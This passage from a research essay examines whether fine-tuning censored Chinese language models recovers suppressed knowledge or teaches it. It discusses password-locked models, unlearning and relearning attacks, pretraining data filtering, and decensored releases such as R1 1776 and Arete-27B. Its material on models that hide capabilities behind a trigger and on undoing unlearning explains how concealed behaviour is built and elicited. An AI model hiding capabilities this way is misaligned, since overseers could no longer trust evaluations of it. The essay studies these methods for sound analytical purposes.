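Checking each claim against the base model first, as Becker and colleagues did, would reduce this risk. It would also give the experimenter a list of facts the model could already recall, though the list would omit facts that the model had stored but did not produce when asked. If the base model mostly repeats the official account, the check could even mark a true claim as unknown and a false one as known, so the experimenter would still need to verify the facts independently.

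### Size, speed and amount of data as evidence

People often infer that fine-tuning recovered an ability, rather than taught it, because the change to the model was too small to contain that ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. So few weights could not store a complex skill, so the model must already have had it.

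One can roughly make this comparison for censored facts. A hundred weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits. If changing them led a model to state hundreds of specific facts that it had previously denied, the facts could not all be in those weights. An adapter with 786,432 weights has far more room, and the ranking test requires little information. Picking the true statement out of four takes two bits, so 15 such choices take 30 bits, which even a hundred weights could hold. Small size is therefore evidence of recovery only if the new answers contain more information than the change to the model could hold. Casademunt and colleagues used adapters of rank 32, so size alone isn't evidence that the rise from 26% to 73% in their experiment was recovery. The evidence there comes from the content of the training data.

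Learning speed is somewhat more useful, because models tend to learn facts faster if they already have some knowledge of them, as both Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and the study of medical codes found. But speed needs a comparison, because Pletenev and colleagues' model learned 500 unknown facts completely within ten passes at a high learning rate, and even faster with paraphrases. A fair test would train the same model on censored facts and on invented ones of the same form and length, for example the arrests of imaginary lawyers in real cities. If it learned the real facts much sooner, it probably already had some trace of them. The experimenter would still have to make sure that the real facts were not just easier to guess, and a faint trace would not show that censorship had hidden an intact account.

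The amount of data is easy to misread in the same way. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information, in many cases from a single example, can unlock a large part of its best performance. But a large effect from a few examples does not show that the model already had the ability. One example was enough to remove most of Llama's refusals, a few might be enough to give a model a new political stance, and 15 can teach it 15 facts.

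Recovered knowledge should be judged by how much correct and specific information the model gives beyond what the training examples contain. If a model trained on 15 facts about Tibet could then name the drafters of Charter 08, that would show it already had some information about the charter. It would matter little whether the training had used 15 examples or 5,000.

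## Experiments where the experimenter knows what the model knows

Nobody outside Alibaba can check what a Qwen model learned about June 1989 during pretraining. When the model names Zhao Ziyang after fine-tuning, researchers have to infer that the name was already in its weights. In other experiments, researchers control what the model knows, so they have less to infer. They hide one of the model's skills, try to erase facts it knows, or keep a subject out of its pretraining text, and then see what further training brings back. Most of this work uses programming problems, dates or medical text rather than politics, but it allows comparisons that studies of censored models have so far lacked.

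### Skills behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The training data gave strong answers to prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. For programming, the locked model had about 7 billion weights and the weaker model about 1 billion. Without the password, the locked model seemed bad at programming. The researchers could add the password to see what it was able to do, so they knew how much ability there was to recover.

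They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without the password, and tested them on other problems. In programming and mathematics, one solution was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 solutions was not much better than training on four. A single solution cannot teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been in the weights.

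Fine-tuning took a few hundred examples on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole program and is easier to memorise. MMLU is the task most like recalling historical facts, so a censored model may well need training on more than one candid answer about Tibet before it will answer candidly about Tiananmen.

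In another task, models had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Fine-tuning the locked model on reference explanations never brought it to the level it reached with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Fine-tuning it on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close to that level. The choice of training answers can therefore limit recovery even when the model has the whole skill.

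Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. Models trained on 512 solutions from one branch of mathematics did as well on the other branches as models trained on examples from all of them. Training on either programming or mathematics helped unlock the other, even when each had its own password. However, the locks were weaker with separate passwords, which may explain part of that result. On MMLU, the amount of spread varied by subject.

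Training on solutions from a subject that the researchers had not locked was not very effective at unlocking the locked ones. By contrast, training the smaller Qwen model that Casademunt and colleagues studied on topics such as exam preparation made it much more accurate about Chinese politics. Its censorship may have depended on something more general than a password lock does. But the experiments with locks suggest that if training on unrelated subjects had failed to improve the Qwen model's accuracy, this would have been poor evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

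### Improvement from weak answers

A correct solution always contains some information that a model could learn from, so training on weak answers is a stricter test of whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge or teaches it. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B, though they often stayed far below the level they reached with the password. Scores improved slightly on two of four tasks even when the training answers came from the weak model that the locked models imitated without the password.

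A model can sometimes surpass its teacher without having known more beforehand. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, a model trained on thousands of the teacher's answers may learn the correct rule, but a few examples are not enough. In follow-up experiments, researchers trained locked models to memorise just a handful of weak answers, and the models then gave stronger answers to other problems. This happened in models with 7 billion weights, in versions of GPT-2 trained from scratch and in toy models. The examples were no better than what the locked models already produced without the password, so the models could not have learned the improvement from them.

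The cause is uncertain, but one suggestion is that once a model has memorised the few weak answers individually, it can predict them without a general habit of answering weakly, so its older behaviour returns everywhere else. An equivalent experiment for censorship would be to train a Qwen model to memorise a few official accounts of events in Tibet and then ask it about Tiananmen. If its answers became more accurate, the official accounts could hardly have taught it the facts.

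Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the model without example answers, by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated answers so poor that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The same problem would arise with a censored model that never gives an accurate account of June 1989, even if its weights contained one.

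### Locks and real censorship

A password lock may be easier to undo than real censorship. The training that installed the lock also taught the model to solve problems well when the password was present, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left the hidden skills more prominent than they would be in an ordinary model. A developer who trains a chatbot to repeat the official account of June 1989 has no reason to train it on the accurate account as well. Among the censored models, GLM-Z1-9B is perhaps the closest to a password-locked one, because Frank found that it answered questions about Tiananmen accurately in English but refused them in Chinese.

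The timing of the lock could also matter, because most of the locks came from fine-tuning a finished model, and such changes are often superficial. To check whether this explained their results, the researchers built small models with 18 million weights that learned to apply simple functions to lists of four numbers. In a weak answer, the model treated 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Some models learned all the functions before receiving the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. Locks present from the start took two to four times as much data to undo, but the number of examples was still small.

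If text from earlier Qwen models introduced some censorship during Qwen3's pretraining, that part of the censorship might be harder to undo. But a toy model that applies 32 functions is very different from a language model that learned about Tiananmen from conflicting documents, so the factor of two to four may not apply to the language model.

### Facts that researchers tried to erase

Unlearning means trying to remove particular information from a trained model without repeating pretraining. A model that has lost a fact can give the same answers as one that only suppresses it, so Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell them apart.

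They define removal strictly. Suppose someone erases the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If nothing is left, the weights should give no clue whether the right answer was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

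Deeb and Roger estimate this with held-out facts. They choose nearly independent facts, so that knowing some does not help anyone work out the rest, and apply the unlearning method to all of them. Then they retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. If it gets the test facts right, the answers must still have been in the weights.

Here is an example with invented figures. A developer makes a model unlearn 1,000 facts, and an experimenter retrains it on 800 of them. The other 200 are tested with one four-choice question each. The model scores 30% on these questions after unlearning and 63% after retraining. The original model scores 70% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is the retrained model's score divided by the original's, 63/70, or 90%. But guessing gives 25%, so a model with no knowledge of these facts would still have a recovery rate of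 36% (25/70). If we subtract the guessing level from both scores, the recovery rate is (63 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 84%.

In the real experiments, Deeb and Roger mainly tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One raised the model's error on the unwanted facts while preserving its performance elsewhere. Another, called RMU, pushed the model's internal activity on those facts toward a random pattern. The third trained the model on false answers. The facts included the years of major twentieth-century events and questions from MMLU. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. Each test set had only 157 questions, and a score averaged over two runs is uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points, which is too little to change the conclusion.

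In one experiment, Deeb and Roger applied RMU, an unlearning method, so forcefully that accuracy on questions about knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the years of events. They conclude that most of the information was hidden rather than removed, which makes these methods much more like refusal training than like deletion.

The method that used false answers is the closest to narrative steering, and its results suggest that a model can be trained on falsehoods about an event and still retain accurate information about it. But Deeb and Roger trained the model on every wrong option for each question, so the training didn't favor any one false account. This method also lowered accuracy less than the other two. Training a model on one consistent official story, repeated in many forms, might do more damage to its knowledge of what happened.

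### When erasure seemed to work

Retraining recovered much less when the model had learned the facts from fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Deeb and Roger taught a model randomly generated birth years for invented people, then applied the unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. In a first version of the experiment, retraining had seemed to recover these facts too, but some of the invented people appeared in the data with more than one birthday. The result changed when the researchers corrected this.

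As a control, they also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its accuracy on the test set reached at most 31.2%, so the training facts revealed little about the test facts. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% corresponds to an accuracy not far from the control's.

Facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues' experiment with Enron addresses fits this explanation, since the models had learned those addresses through fine-tuning and recovery failed after deliberate unlearning. A model's knowledge of June 1989 would normally come from pretraining, so it should be harder to erase. But Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and random birth years also differ from history in having no connections to anything else in the model's training text.

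A low score could also mean that the test had missed information that was still there. To check, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, so they knew where the information was. They trained it until it got 98% right. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, which could hide the information but not remove it from the first. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unwanted birthdays but was still 82% on those of other invented people, which the model was supposed to keep. After retraining, accuracy on the unwanted birthdays quickly rose to 83%. The test had found most of the hidden information, even though unlearning had hidden only particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general.

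### Unlearning that resists retraining

Later methods do much better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at how unlearning changes a model's internal activity. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which that activity varies most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the model along these directions, and retraining soon reverses the changes. For direction k, their approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses is

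1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · n)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the calculation, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They also combine it with CIR, an existing technique that filters each training update in a similar way, and with either RMU or another method called MLP Breaking.

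The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about the years of twentieth-century events. The original model answered 68.4% of these questions correctly and scored 65.1% on MMLU.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | After retraining on other events | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
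| RMU with both | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

With RMU, most of the improvement came from CIR, and the combination still lowered the MMLU score by almost eight points. MLP Breaking with both additions damaged general knowledge less, and after retraining the model scored only six points above guessing.

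These results don't prove that the years had gone from the weights, because the formula describes how quickly retraining reverses a change, not whether the information still exists. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining could not reliably rebuild the minor directions, but they did not test other ways of recovering the facts, such as unusual prompts. Deeb and Roger had already warned that their test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model. High accuracy after retraining is still strong evidence that the facts were there, but low accuracy could mean either that they were gone or that retraining failed to recover them.

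Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use more persistent unlearning to suppress beneficial knowledge, and they found that their method also improved resistance in Qwen3-8B. If a developer used the method to censor the events of June 1989, a short round of fine-tuning might recover little, and an outside researcher could easily conclude that the model didn't know about them.

The choice of retraining text also affects how much is recovered. *BLUR* (2025) compared three unlearning methods and found that further training brought answers closer to the original model's even when the text had little to do with the unlearned subject, though closely related text brought back more. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that lower the probability of the unwanted text generally resisted retraining on the same subject better than methods that alter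 internal activity, but could be less resistant to training on other subjects. A single failed attempt at decensoring may therefore reflect the fit between the method and the training text more than the model's knowledge.

### Models that never read the material

Researchers can be most certain that a model doesn't know a subject if they keep it out of the pretraining text. *Deep Ignorance* pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on a hazardous subject. Its strongest filter removed 8 to 10% of all documents. The models trained on filtered text scored close to guessing on questions about the subject, with little or no loss of other knowledge.

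The researchers trained the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. All of them improved, but the filtered models still did worse than the original unfiltered one. The researchers compared them with models that had been trained on the unfiltered data and then put through circuit breaking, a method that disrupts internal activity on a chosen subject. Those models returned to the original model's level after only a little training.

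An even more useful comparison came from training both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not improve on the missing subject, so the text did not teach them the answers. The models with circuit breaking improved rapidly after training on the same text, so they must have stored the knowledge beforehand. The Tiananmen studies lack this control.

Filtering is never perfect, so "never learned" usually means "learned very little". Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from fragments in English documents. They removed medical material token by token, cutting a medical phrase from an otherwise harmless article and keeping the rest. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well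 as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to reducing the computing power by a factor of only about 30.

They also measured how much medical text the models needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model treated with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than one trained with token removal, even though it started out much worse at predicting medical text. Poor performance before retraining is thus a bad guide to how much a model has stored, because suppression can make a model perform worse than one that lacks the knowledge.

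### Recognising and refusing a subject without knowing it

Rathi and Radford also fitted linear probes to separate medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on models trained without medical text as on the unfiltered ones, but they did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model can apparently detect that a subject is unfamiliar without knowing much about it, so Frank's probes for political sensitivity might work on a model that had read almost nothing about the sensitive subjects.

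Refusals are no better as a sign of knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse consumer medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on text with whole medical documents removed refused many ordinary requests too. Removing the refusals from a filtered model would uncover hardly any medical knowledge.

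A model that lacks the knowledge may still answer fluently. Some of the filtered models' medical answers were coherent but completely false, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Qwen3-8B's answer about Pearl Harbor in Frank's experiment looked similar but may have had a different cause.

### Relearning speed as evidence

Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a model that never learned the information would need. Experiments can measure this number using models trained on data with that information filtered out, and it is surprisingly low.

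In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the text, and pretrained models on the rest. For some models, they also interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. They then trained every model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on the unfiltered text. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion weights.

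| Method | Added error on medical questions before PubMed training | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.47× |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.16× |
| DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.36× |

The error column shows how much the model's loss on correct answers to medical questions exceeded the unfiltered model's. RMU's effect was the largest before PubMed training, but DETER's lasted far longer.

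Even so, the amounts of text are tiny. The document-filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, and DETER resisted fine-tuning for only 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining. That is too little text to learn medicine from. A likely explanation is that predicting PubMed text depends a good deal on its vocabulary, its style and the way researchers report results. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages and had no special training on PubMed, so a model that quickly adapted to the style of research papers could match it without knowing as much. Related biology, which the filter mostly left in place, would also have helped.

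The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged behind the unfiltered ones after training on about 3,000 times as much text. The comparison is loose because those models were larger and the subject was different. *Deep Ignorance* also tested its models on factual questions rather than on how well they predicted a kind of writing. Fast improvement on the style of a subject is weak evidence of stored knowledge, and weaker than fast improvement on specific answers.

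Multiple-choice questions can make this distinction harder to draw. Always choosing the longest of four answers would score 46% on the original version of the main test used for *Deep Ignorance*, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added false documents about the missing subject to the training text, expecting this to lower the filtered models' scores further, but it often raised them. False documents could not have taught the right answers, and the researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

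General improvement can also look like recovery. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most unlearned models started below 40% accuracy, where guessing gave about 35%. After one pass through data similar to, but distinct from, the unlearned material, they scored more than 45%, and after five passes they reached about 50%. This suggests that the unlearning had mainly hidden the knowledge, but part of the gain may have come from the models getting better at the kind of question, since accuracy also rose on material that the researchers had not tried to remove.

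Slow relearning is just as ambiguous. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered and DETER models were both trained without the most medical documents, yet the DETER model needed 20 times as much text to relearn medicine. Glarou and Jaggi don't establish whether DETER removed some remaining medical knowledge or arranged the model's internal activity in a way that made medicine harder to learn. Deeb and Roger also examined a technique meant to make a model resist fine-tuning on chosen material. Slow progress could easily have been mistaken for missing knowledge until a wider search for training settings brought the model to the same accuracy as the original.

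A short training run on accurate articles about Chinese politics would therefore prove little by itself, even if the censored model soon predicted similar articles well. Researchers would need to compare it with a model whose pretraining text left the events out. DETER and the filtered medical models show that researchers can build such controls with about 1 or 2 billion weights, but building one the size of the larger Qwen models would be expensive.

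## Released models and what their makers measured

Companies and hobbyists also decensor Chinese models for other people to use. They mainly want a chatbot that answers, so they have little reason to build a control model trained without text about June 1989. Nearly all the published figures come from the models' makers, few of whom tried to find out where the new answers came from.

### R1 1776 and the effect of compression

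Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in 2025 as an uncensored version of DeepSeek-R1. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics, compiled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on these prompts. The new model reportedly kept R1's reasoning ability. With more than 130 prompts per topic on average, the data could easily have included the censored facts, so a correct answer about Tiananmen from R1 1776 doesn't show whether the model learned it from this data or already knew it.

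Perplexity checked its model with a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for refusals without a fixed list. Their program writes the first words of a model's reply, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and lets the model continue. It then tries six requests about each topic the model lists and counts the topic as refused if the model refuses at least half of them. It uses the refused topics to start further searches. The program found 83% of the known topics when tested on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose refusal training is public.

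The researchers tested a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, not the full 671-billion-weight model. The copy with 8-bit weights refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive for the Chinese government, including Taiwan, human rights and historical events, while the copy with 16-bit weights refused none of them. The paper's introduction mentions only that the decensored model still had many such refusals, which makes the failure sound more general than it was. The failure did affect customers, though. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit model during development but then served the 8-bit one through its API. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

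Quantisation saves memory by storing weights in fewer bits. An 8-bit format rounds each weight to the nearest of at most 256 values, which could partly undo fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. Suppose training moved a weight from 0.502 to 0.504, and the 8-bit format can store only multiples of 0.008. Both numbers round to 0.504, so the change is lost. Other weights lie near the boundary between two storable values, where a slight change can move them a whole step, so rounding distorts the effect of the training rather than exactly reversing it. Rager and colleagues did not test whether quantisation partly undid the fine-tuning of R1 1776.

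The 8-bit copy also left its reasoning blank before refusing to explain Tiananmen, as R1 does. But blank reasoning alone is not enough to cause a refusal. When the researchers forced DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

However rounding brought the refusals back, it added no information about Taiwan or Tiananmen. The refusals must have come from the weights that Perplexity had already decensored, so its training had hidden the censorship without removing it. Because the two copies differ only by rounding, they presumably store almost the same facts about 1989, but only one of them gives those facts.

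Many of the facts in the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 probably came from Meta. DeepSeek retrained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B for reasoning, and Perplexity then decensored the result. Llama refused none of the Chinese political topics in the researchers' tests, while DeepSeek's version refused them. On their project page, Rager and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 described the student-led protests of 1989 when they began its reasoning with the words "I know that". So the smaller R1 1776 very likely had at least the outline of these events before Perplexity trained it. The argument from ancestry doesn't apply to the full R1, because DeepSeek pretrained that model itself.

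### Arete-27B and the claim of a shallow bias

Nous Research, an American AI lab, released Arete-27B on 6 November 2026, according to LLM Reference's catalogue entry *Nous Research*. Arete is a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* quotes the lab's stated aim "to reinforce Western values".

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда* that Nous trained Qwen on about 52.8 million tokens in two passes. Nous used Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, apparently to write the answers that Qwen learned from. It then tested the retrained model on 803 prompts in seven categories: free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. According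 to iXBT, answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, about the same as for the Western models Nous tested, and factual accuracy rose from 2.32 to 2.98 on a five-point scale.

Nous concludes that Qwen's bias was shallow, "applied late" and "applied thin", and that the training removed it without disturbing anything underneath. The lab points out that 52.8 million tokens are insignificant next to pretraining, but they are as much text as 500 short novels. That could be enough to teach a model the modern history of China in great detail, so the size of the data set is no evidence that Qwen already had the facts.

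The ease of removing the bias is also weak evidence that it came late. Waight and colleagues moved Llama 2's answers toward Beijing's view with only 6,400 articles, but that is no reason to think the view was already in Llama, hidden by later training. Short training can override what a model learned in pretraining as well as what it learned afterwards. Nous also says that the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away". If so, the ease of installing Western values in Qwen doesn't show that those values, or the facts that came with them, were already in the model.

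The accuracy scores fit poorly with the idea that censorship is a thin layer over intact knowledge. Propaganda almost disappeared, but accuracy rose by only 0.66 points, about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. Removing propaganda is also unlikely to explain the whole rise. Propaganda disappeared from about 21% of the answers. If only those answers had become more accurate, they would have gained an average of 3.1 points each (0.66/0.21), moving from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. Answers that never contained propaganda probably scored higher too. This could be due to weaker suppression, facts learned from Inkling, or a scoring method that favoured the new style.

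Comparing Arete with the Qwen3.8 base model would be a stronger test of whether the bias came late, if researchers could get that model.

### Recovered facts and a new slant

Arete could have both recovered facts and acquired a slant. It might now describe the shooting in Beijing correctly because it no longer suppresses what it knew, and praise free markets because Inkling does. The evaluation can't separate the two, because many answers about ideology or free markets are judgements, not facts. If it counts only propaganda that matches the Chinese government's position, it would also miss a slant in any other direction.

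Matching Western models is a doubtful standard too, because they have their own restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from DeepSeek and five American companies. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, but only 14% of those about five freer countries.

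Nous first planned to use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but rejected it for reflecting Chinese values too strongly. Nous suspects that Nvidia used Chinese open models to train Nemotron. The decision suggests that Nous expected Qwen to pick up the slant of whatever model it learned from. That would be a smaller concern if the training only uncovered answers that Qwen already had.

For comparison, an experimenter could train a second copy of Qwen3.8 on answers to the same prompts from Nemotron, the rejected model. Opinions that differed between the two copies would probably come from their teachers. Specific facts that both copies gave correctly, and that neither teacher's answers stated or implied, would probably come from Qwen. If Arete gave the same wrong date for an event as Inkling, and the original Qwen did not, Arete must have learned that date in training.

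One could also ask about subjects that embarrass Western governments, such as the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians in 1968. Removing Chinese censorship should not make these answers less accurate. If Arete became vaguer about My Lai as it became more specific about Tiananmen, it would have a new slant. The evidence that its facts about Tiananmen were correct would still stand, but "uncensored" would be a poor description of the model. Like the earlier test with true and false criticisms of China, this one is meant to distinguish a change in stance from a gain in knowledge.

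### An adapter trained on 492 pairs

A hobbyist who publishes as nbeerbower used far less data on an earlier model, Qwen3.6-27B. The description on FriendliAI, a site that hosts models, lists 492 training pairs, half in English and half in Chinese. Each pair has a preferred answer and a rejected one. The training method, called ORPO, minimises

−log P₊ − β · log σ(log odds₊ − log odds₋)

where P₊ is the model's average probability per token for the preferred answer, odds₊ is P₊/(1 − P₊), odds₋ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term is ordinary training on the preferred answer, which can teach facts. The second, with a weight β of 0.1, pushes the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one.

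The test had 18 questions that named a censored event and four neutral questions, such as "What happened in Beijing during June 1989?" An answer passed if it contained at least one required fact and no phrase typical of the official account. The table also includes a merged model, which combines weights from variants of Qwen3.6, and the later tests on Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Passed, event named (of 18) | Passed, neutral question (of 4) |
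|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with adapter | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Merged Qwen3.6 model | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Merged Qwen3.6 model with adapter | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with an adapter trained on Qwen3.6 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with its own adapter | 12 | 0 |

The Qwen3.6 figures are averages over five attempts at each question. The model had failed every time on questions about the "Tank Man", who blocked a column of tanks in Beijing, but answered them all with the adapter. On the purge of Zhao Ziyang, its pass rate rose from 20% to 80%. No test question appeared in the training data, but the data covered at least some of the same topics in different wording. The gains may therefore come from what the model learned from the preferred answers.

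The hobbyist thinks the adapter "teaches content, not disposition", because the model began to confirm facts but rarely volunteered them. Confirming is easier because a question that names an event gives the model part of the answer, and one required fact is enough to pass.

A control vector made from the same data scored much higher on the neutral questions, at 3.8 out of 4. A control vector is a fixed list of numbers that the user adds to the model's hidden states as it answers. Because it changes the hidden states in the same way for every question, it can store little information about individual events. Its score is therefore better evidence of recovered knowledge than any of the adapter's results, although a general shift toward words like "massacre" could supply a required fact by itself, and four questions are a very small sample.

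### Qwen3.8's unchanged Tiananmen answers

A new adapter trained on the same 492 pairs did no better on Qwen3.8-27B than one borrowed from Qwen3.6, according to results on FriendliAI. The model still failed ten questions in all three attempts, as it had before training. Seven were about the events of 1989 and their aftermath, and the other three were about Hong Kong's national security law, Falun Gong and Xinjiang. It gave the same refusal word for word, warning the user that their statements might be false and potentially illegal. But the original Qwen3.8 already answered questions about Liu Xiaobo, the camps in Xinjiang and the 1959 uprising in Tibet.

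According to the page, Alibaba's new model has a targeted suppression of Tiananmen that resists training, but its underlying knowledge is intact. The page attributes the failure to the model rather than the data because the same recipe had reached 18 out of 18 on the Qwen3.6 line. But that figure and the overall score of 28 out of 29 closely match the results of the merged Qwen3.6 model, which scored 18 out of 18 without an adapter. If the 18 out of 18 refers to the merged model, the training contributed nothing to it. On the unmerged models, the adapter raised the score out of 18 by 5.2 points on Qwen3.6 and by 2 on Qwen3.8. Qwen3.8 still looks more resistant, but the difference is much smaller than that between complete success and complete failure.

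The training recipes also differed. The Qwen3.6 description lists one pass of ORPO, because the run stopped early to avoid running out of memory. The Qwen3.8 page lists three passes and calls the method DPO, which compares the two answers but, unlike ORPO, has no separate term for learning the preferred one. The Qwen3.8 test always took the most probable next token, while the Qwen3.6 test chose tokens partly at random, a method the hobbyist had found to produce less censored answers.

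The training pairs may also have left out the new stock refusal. If the rejected answers only gave the official account, preference training would make that account less likely but have little effect on the refusal. According to the page, more data or a larger adapter might work, and 29 questions give only a rough measurement. The result doesn't show whether Qwen3.8 has the facts about 1989, because a model can give a stock refusal with or without them.

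Arete, which started from the same Qwen3.8, reportedly did much better, possibly because it was trained on more data. Even if each of the hobbyist's answers were 500 tokens long, the 492 pairs would contain about half a million tokens, less than 1% of what Nous used. But Arete may also have the same failure despite its figures. One percent of 803 prompts is about eight, so a model could score 1% and still give censored answers to a handful of Tiananmen questions. Refusals might not count as propaganda either. Giving Arete the ten questions that Qwen3.8 kept failing would show whether it fails them too.

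### Interpretic AI's weight edit

A third attempt on Qwen3.8-27B came from Interpretic AI, which released its version on 31 October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that the company used Pan and Xu's questions, in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the original model's 113 answers to politically sensitive questions to be censored, compared with four of the modified model's.

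| Who changed Qwen3.8-27B | Method | Own test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research | Training on 52.8 million tokens | 803 prompts about values | 22% propaganda | 1% |
| Interpretic AI | "Targeted weight edit" | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 87% censored | 4% |
| Maker of the adapter | 492 preference pairs | 22 questions about China | 55% failed | 45% |

All three tests started from the same model, so the first column of results shows how much the failure rate depends on the questions and on what counts as a failure. Nous asked about many subjects that nobody censors, such as free markets, which would lower its rate. Interpretic asked only in Chinese, which probably raised its rate. SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the previous Qwen3 generation in May 2025 and found the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English, and less consistent censorship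 in Finnish.

Interpretic's result could be better evidence of recovery than Arete's. If the company edited the weights without using text that contained the facts, and the new answers were correct and specific, those facts must have come from Qwen. But the company has published no paper or code for the edit, and its model page does not identify the AI judge or mention any human check of its verdicts. According to the page, a substantive answer is not necessarily correct. When Frank removed a political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but gave a wrong answer, describing Pearl Harbor, which a judge looking only for censorship could have passed.

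As of 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication of these measurements and no response from the Qwen team. Arete came out five days later, and its figures also come from its developer.

### A student trained on a censored model

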